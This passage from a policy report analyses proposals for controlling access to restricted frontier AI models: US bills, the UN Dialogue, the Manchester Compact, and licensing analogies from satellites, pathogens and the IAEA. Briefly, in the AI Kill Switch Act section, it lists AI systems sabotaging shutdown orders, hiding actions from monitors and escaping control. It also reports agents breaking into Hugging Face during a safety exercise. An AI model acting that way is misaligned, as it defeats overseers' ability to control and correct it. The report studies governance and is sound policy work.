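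Other states are trying to depend less on the United States. Macron promised more funding for French AI. By January 2026, before Mythos, governments in more than 50 countries had almost 130 projects to build independent AI capability, according to an index that Kurosaki cites. Many of these "sovereign AI" projects build on other developers' models. Of those based on an open model, more than a third use a US one, according to the National Law Review. The United Arab Emirates' K2 Think and Singapore's SEA-LION both use versions of Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

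Keeping a copy of the weights on its own servers gives a country partial independence, because nobody can switch that copy off remotely. The country still depends on foreign companies for the next base model and for most of the chips, and its own version will usually be less capable than the restricted models that caused the concern.

China offers another route. At its World AI Conference in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in the experts' meeting noted that no Western country and few African ones had joined, and that China had so far helped other countries more through open-weight models than through diplomatic commitments.

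Chatham House, a British think tank, argues that dependence also weakens demand for binding rules, because middle-sized powers that worry about losing access to frontier technology are less willing to support strict regulation of the countries and companies that supply it. The governments with the strongest reason to want an international rule on access may therefore be reluctant to press for one.

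### The UN Dialogue and the Manchester Compact

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries took part, with over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for guaranteed access for developing countries. The written result was a non-binding summary by the two chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia.

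UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas where the chairs saw agreement emerging: AI's benefits, the divide between countries, human rights, and international cooperation. It calls access to relevant technologies essential but says that countries must build "capacity, not access alone". That is sensible advice for a country with few security staff, but the document gives states no way to request a particular model or contest a refusal. Tanner and colleagues note that the Dialogue is mandated to hold only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

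Britain hopes to get a firmer agreement from the G20, a group of large economies that it will lead in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four intended guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
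- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These could improve what outsiders know about unreleased models. None covers the choice between two honest applicants, and the last gives developers another reason to restrict access. Burnham had made a broader promise in September of global standards for the "transparency and access" that countries need to prepare, as ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger infraestructuras críticas* (2026) reported in Spanish. The promised access could have been for government testers, defenders or both, but the November list did not include access.

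The compact is still a proposal. According to a Politico analysis carried by Enikos.gr, few people know what form it will take, and it will need support from both the United States and China. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that Washington planned to ask G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. President Trump wrote that month that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*.

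Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish draft standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. Burnham hopes for agreement at the Manchester summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* says will be held on 27 and 28 November 2027. That is almost a year away, and open-weight models have recently taken only about half that long to match closed ones at hacking.

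## Proposals to bring release decisions under law

The international talks are unlikely to bind any developer before late 2027. The proposals that could take effect sooner are mostly bills in the US Congress, and nearly all of them would give officials the power to stop a dangerous model. A few would also limit how officials use that power. Very few deal with how a developer or a government should choose among the organisations that want access to a restricted model.

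### Power to stop a release

The most demanding option is approval regulation, as Mark and Scher (2025) call it in *Governing AI R&D*. A developer would have to show an agency that a model was safe, and get its approval, before training the model, publishing its weights or opening remote access to it. Aircraft makers need similar approval for new designs.

Under the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a developer could release a model without permission, but the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a present or impending danger of harm on the scale that California's law covers, for example from a cyber weapon built with the model's help. The power would cover development and in-house use as well as deployment, so the secretary could act on a model that had not been made public.

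An emergency order would go through these steps:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect at once and lapses after 45 days at the latest.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. Commerce must decide within 30 days of the request, share the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order.
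3. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which can cancel it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

If this bill had been law in June 2026, Anthropic would have received a written description of the danger and the conditions for lifting the order, and Congress would have had a copy within three days. But the June order lasted only 18 days, so it could have been provisional throughout. The bill bars courts from reviewing provisional orders, except on constitutional grounds, and the agency's hearing might not have ended before the order did. Anthropic's customers would have had no right to take part in that hearing.

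The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but could not itself stop the model.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security act only after an incident. Such incidents include an AI system sabotaging an order to shut down, hiding its actions from a monitor, escaping its developer's control, or taking an unintended action that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Developers would have to keep the technical means to cut off a single user or shut down the whole system. They would also have to tell users, where practicable, how an order under the bill might affect them, which the FRONTIER Act does not require. The bill sets no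 expiry date for orders.

The bill also leaves out incidents that occur during "structured testing". That might exclude incidents like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming, one form of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

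Members introduced both bills in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's bill-tracking entry, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists no step after the bill's referral to two committees. Both bills, like the Remote Access Security Act, will lapse unless Congress passes them by early January 2027.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to act before a dangerous model exists. Sanders's office announced their bill on 3 September, before its full text was public. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, and companies could face "the corporate death penalty". The definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human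 cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale meet it. The bill had not become law by early December.

The developers' proposals give officials less power. Under the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web. This would protect developers better than the FRONTIER Act, under which court review comes last, but officials who needed to act within hours would first have to gather their evidence.

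OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the day of the June executive order, proposes that CAISI test the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model, and a developer could release its model if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement would therefore be only as strong as CAISI's staffing. The requirement would also apply only before "public release", so a developer could probably give 200 selected partners access to an untested model for months.

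| Proposal | When officials could act | What they could do | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | When a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend or restrict development, in-house use or deployment | Only after a final order, apart from constitutional claims |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After a serious incident | Order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown | By a federal appeals court, if the developer asks within 60 days |
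| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Before development | Enforce a ban and a temporary pause | Not covered in the sponsors' summary |
| Anthropic's draft bill | When they can prove an imminent catastrophic risk | Ask a court to block the model | Before the model is blocked |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Before public release | Test the model and recommend changes | Little to review, because officials could not block a release |

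### Limits on the executive

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. No other statute could authorize such a restriction unless it expressly mentioned the section of the act that creates the procedure, and a developer could sue over an action that bypassed the procedure.

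This protection depends on the reason officials give. In June, Commerce relied partly on the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain Anthropic's models. It could give that reason again and argue that the danger, though serious, was not an imminent catastrophe. Officials would then face fewer procedural requirements when they cited a smaller danger than when they cited a larger one. The Center for American Progress wants to close this loophole by requiring disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override whatever legal authority officials use.

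A congressional override is hard to design. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by a vote that bypasses the president. Congress would have to pass a resolution that the president could veto, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds majority in each house. In 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency declaration on the Mexican border, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto. If an order instead expired after 90 days unless Congress passed a law to extend it, the president would need Congress's support to keep a model off the market. Orders under the FRONTIER Act expire after 90 days, but the secretary can renew them without Congress's approval.

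Formal limits also do little about informal requests. According to thezvi in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, the White House at first refused to let Anthropic widen Project Glasswing, and Anthropic complied although the legal basis was unclear. The FRONTIER Act covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model on the stated grounds. That might include such a request, but a developer would have to sue the government to find out.

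### Rules for choosing users

None of the five proposals sets criteria for who gets access to a restricted model. In an emergency under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could stop a developer from supplying "particular persons or categories of persons", but could not require it to give anyone access.

The bill might even reduce what the public learns about restricted releases. A developer that supplied a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons could postpone its public report, as long as it sent the report to Commerce. Glasswing's partners used Mythos Preview for weeks before the announcement, which seems to fit this exception. The bill would also override state rules on the same subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the bill's targets.

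A small amendment could help applicants. The bill already requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual audit of whether they do. If the framework also had to contain the rules for admitting users, the audit would cover refusals, and a developer that broke its own rules would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

Congress could also require developers to give reasons when they refuse access, as it already does for lenders. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down a loan application must generally notify the applicant within 30 days and either give specific reasons or explain how to get them, but it does not have to make the loan. An AI developer could similarly tell the maintainer of hospital software that the maintainer's login system was too weak, without revealing how the developer detects impostors. An appeals body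 could then order a second review by different staff.

Toh and Jain propose that public bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, set the conditions of access. Each system would be assessed on its capability, its autonomy, the harm it could do in its field, and its purpose and safety record, then placed in the highest of three tiers that any of these factors indicated. Anyone could use systems in the lowest tier anonymously, but only vetted organisations could use those in the highest, and their access would be recorded. Access to the highest tier would depend on legitimate need, organisational responsibility, technical safeguards and the consequences of misuse. The maintainer could make a good case on need, but so could thousands of other companies, and these criteria do not rank them.

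### Licences for satellite images

US law already governs who may obtain some sensitive products of private companies. Under the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, a company needs a Commerce Department licence to operate a private imaging satellite. The department must decide within 120 days or tell the applicant which issues remain. If it refuses a licence, the applicant can have a formal hearing and then go to court.

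Since 2020 the restrictions have depended on what other companies can sell:

- Tier 1 covers satellites whose images are substantially the same as those available from companies without a US licence. These satellites face few restrictions.
- Tier 2 covers images that only other US-licensed companies can match. The government can order temporary limits on taking or distributing them, for example during a conflict.
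- Tier 3 covers images that nobody else can supply. The government can add special conditions, but these are temporary and can last three years at most.

A similar test would suit restricted AI models. Controls on a model like Mythos would loosen once an open-weight model could do the same work, and officials would not have to rewrite a capability threshold every few months.

The Act also requires a licensed operator to offer any government, including a foreign one, the unprocessed images of that government's own territory on reasonable terms. By analogy, a law could require a developer to scan a software maker's own code on request and hand over the flaws it found. The hospital maintainer would get much of the benefit of Mythos without being able to use it to find flaws in other people's software.

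The comparison fails in three ways. First, a country's borders are mostly public knowledge, but an impostor could claim to own code that they wanted to attack. Second, each scan of a large program takes computing power and expert time, whereas a satellite operator can sell the same picture many times. Third, the Act regulates the operator more than its customers, so a newspaper or aid group that cannot buy an image has no right of appeal, and the rule on a government's own territory helps only governments.

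### Rules on dangerous pathogens

The US rules on "select agents", such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, regulate the recipient much more closely. They rest on a 2002 law against bioterrorism, and the health and agriculture departments run them together. A laboratory that wants one of these agents must meet four main requirements:

- It registers with one of the departments, names a responsible official and prepares plans for security, safety and emergencies.
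- Everyone who will have access passes a check by the FBI. The law bars several groups, including fugitives and people convicted of crimes punishable by more than a year in prison.
- It gets approval for each transfer in advance, and the supplier may send the agent only to a registered recipient.
- It keeps records of its stock and of who had access, and reports any theft, loss or release immediately.

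A laboratory or person that fails these checks can appeal. The government may consider secret evidence without showing it to the applicant, but the applicant can challenge the final decision in court. Withholding this evidence partly addresses the developers' worry that impostors would learn from an appeal how to pass next time.

For AI, such a system would move vetting from several companies to one public body. The maintainer would prove its identity and security once. A statute would define the deciding official's powers, and the maintainer could challenge a refusal. Anthropic's top access tier already involves the US government in each application, but without those protections.

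The rules would still not guarantee the maintainer access to a model, because registration allows a laboratory to hold a pathogen but does not oblige a supplier to sell it one. The rules also work for a fixed list of organisms and a few hundred registered organisations, whereas a general-purpose model gains new abilities with each version and many thousands of software makers could reasonably ask for it. Inspectors can check for missing vials, but a thief can copy a file of model weights and leave the original in place.

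### An agency on the atomic model

OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Proposals of this kind usually focus on inspection. The IAEA checks whether states have diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses. It cannot punish a state for a violation, but its board can report the violation to the UN Security Council.

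The agency's statute also deals with allocation. A member state can ask for help obtaining nuclear material for a peaceful project. The board must consider, among other things, whether the project is useful and safe, whether available material is fairly distributed, and the special needs of underdeveloped areas. In practice, states have mostly bought fuel from other states and companies. But since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for members that meet its inspection conditions and cannot get reactor fuel elsewhere.

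An AI agency could hold a similar reserve of guaranteed computing time on a restricted model, for use by a country whose access a supplier had cut off. Such a reserve would have helped foreign hospitals in June 2026. It would need the consent of the United States, whose order caused that cutoff. It would also need to be set up faster than the uranium reserve, which took 13 years from the first offer of money to the first delivery.

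### Constitutional limits on a US licence

A US licensing law would first have to deal with the First Amendment, and no court has settled whether a model's weights count as speech. The best-known precedent comes from the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, needed the State Department's permission to share an encryption program. The department refused, and a federal judge held that the program's source code was speech, according to Lawfare. The judge found the refusal to be an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before publication. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion for a rehearing that never finished, according to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026).

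Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) argue in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that weights differ from source code because humans neither write them nor can read them. They expect courts to uphold a safety rule that targets what weights do, as long as it serves a substantial public interest and restricts expression no more than necessary. Another essay in Lawfare treats language models as "pure speech", which would require the rule to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly drawn. The first view seems stronger for a law about hacking ability than for one that let officials judge a model's political answers.

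*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. Mark and Scher take four such protections from earlier cases on permits: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify a refusal.

*Gov’t hits kill switch on Anthropic!* (2026), published in the free-speech newsletter The Eternally Radical Idea, called the June order a prior restraint or a licensing system. Commerce had published no standard, so the order would have failed the first of these requirements. The FRONTIER Act would do better, but a court might object that it allows almost no judicial review for 45 days.

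A ban on publishing research faces a much stricter test. The government must show that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about hydrogen bomb design, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Officials would probably have had to meet this test to stop Anthropic and OpenAI from publishing the cryptographic weaknesses they found in 2026, but the companies agreed to withhold the details, so no judge had to decide.

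The executive also can't create a licensing system on its own. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency has such authority over frontier models. They reject the Defense Production Act as a basis for licensing because Congress wrote it to secure supplies, and a licence would restrict supply.

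The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process generally requires the federal government to give notice and a fair hearing before it takes away a person's liberty or property. A legal entitlement to a licence can count as property, but a hope of getting one does not. Mark and Scher therefore advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and from when. How a statute defines entitlements would matter to users too. If it said that an agency "shall" admit every applicant that meets published conditions, a qualified hospital supplier would have a right that courts could protect. If it said "may", the supplier probably would not. Neither wording would give the supplier a constitutional claim against Anthropic, because the Constitution restrains the government, not private companies.

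### Capture, delay, abuse and open weights

Large developers could help write the rules and then use them against smaller rivals. The FRONTIER Act limits this danger by requiring a licensed verifier only for developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that companies in the tier below need only an audit of whether they follow their own framework. But the largest developers would choose and pay their verifiers, and the bill would protect verifiers from most lawsuits over disasters they had failed to foresee. Developers would find it harder to influence verifiers if an official assigned them at random.

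Delay is a more serious problem. Mark and Scher warn that setting up a new agency could take years, and that a court will strike down rules that lack careful reasoning. The FRONTIER Act gives Commerce 180 days to write its first rules, about as long as a restricted model stays ahead of open-weight ones at hacking. The rules would therefore have to set out procedures rather than name particular abilities that may soon be common. OpenAI proposes letting a release go ahead when CAISI misses its deadline. That is sensible for an ordinary update, but it could also allow the most dangerous models, such as Mythos, to be released because CAISI had too few testers.

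A hostile administration could also use a licensing law to punish a developer it disliked. But officials have already restricted access without such a law, and Neil Chilson, whom thezvi cites, argues that informal decisions can be worse than formal rules because they favour insiders. A statute at least gives the developer something to cite in court. It would not fully protect the developer if a secretary claimed to have secret evidence of a coming catastrophe, because judges tend to defer to such claims. That is a good reason to limit every order to a short period and to give the developer's lawyers access to the evidence under security rules.

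A licence has little effect once a model's weights are public, though Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind a developer and those knowingly acting with it, but not an unrelated person who had already downloaded the weights. It would also be hard to enforce against a developer in China.

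The law could still govern the months before an equivalent open-weight model appears, but it would have to work quickly. A provisional order followed by one final order could together last 135 days, nearly three-quarters of a six-month lead. If an appeal over access took six months, it would end at about the time the hospital maintainer could download a similar model without needing anyone's permission.
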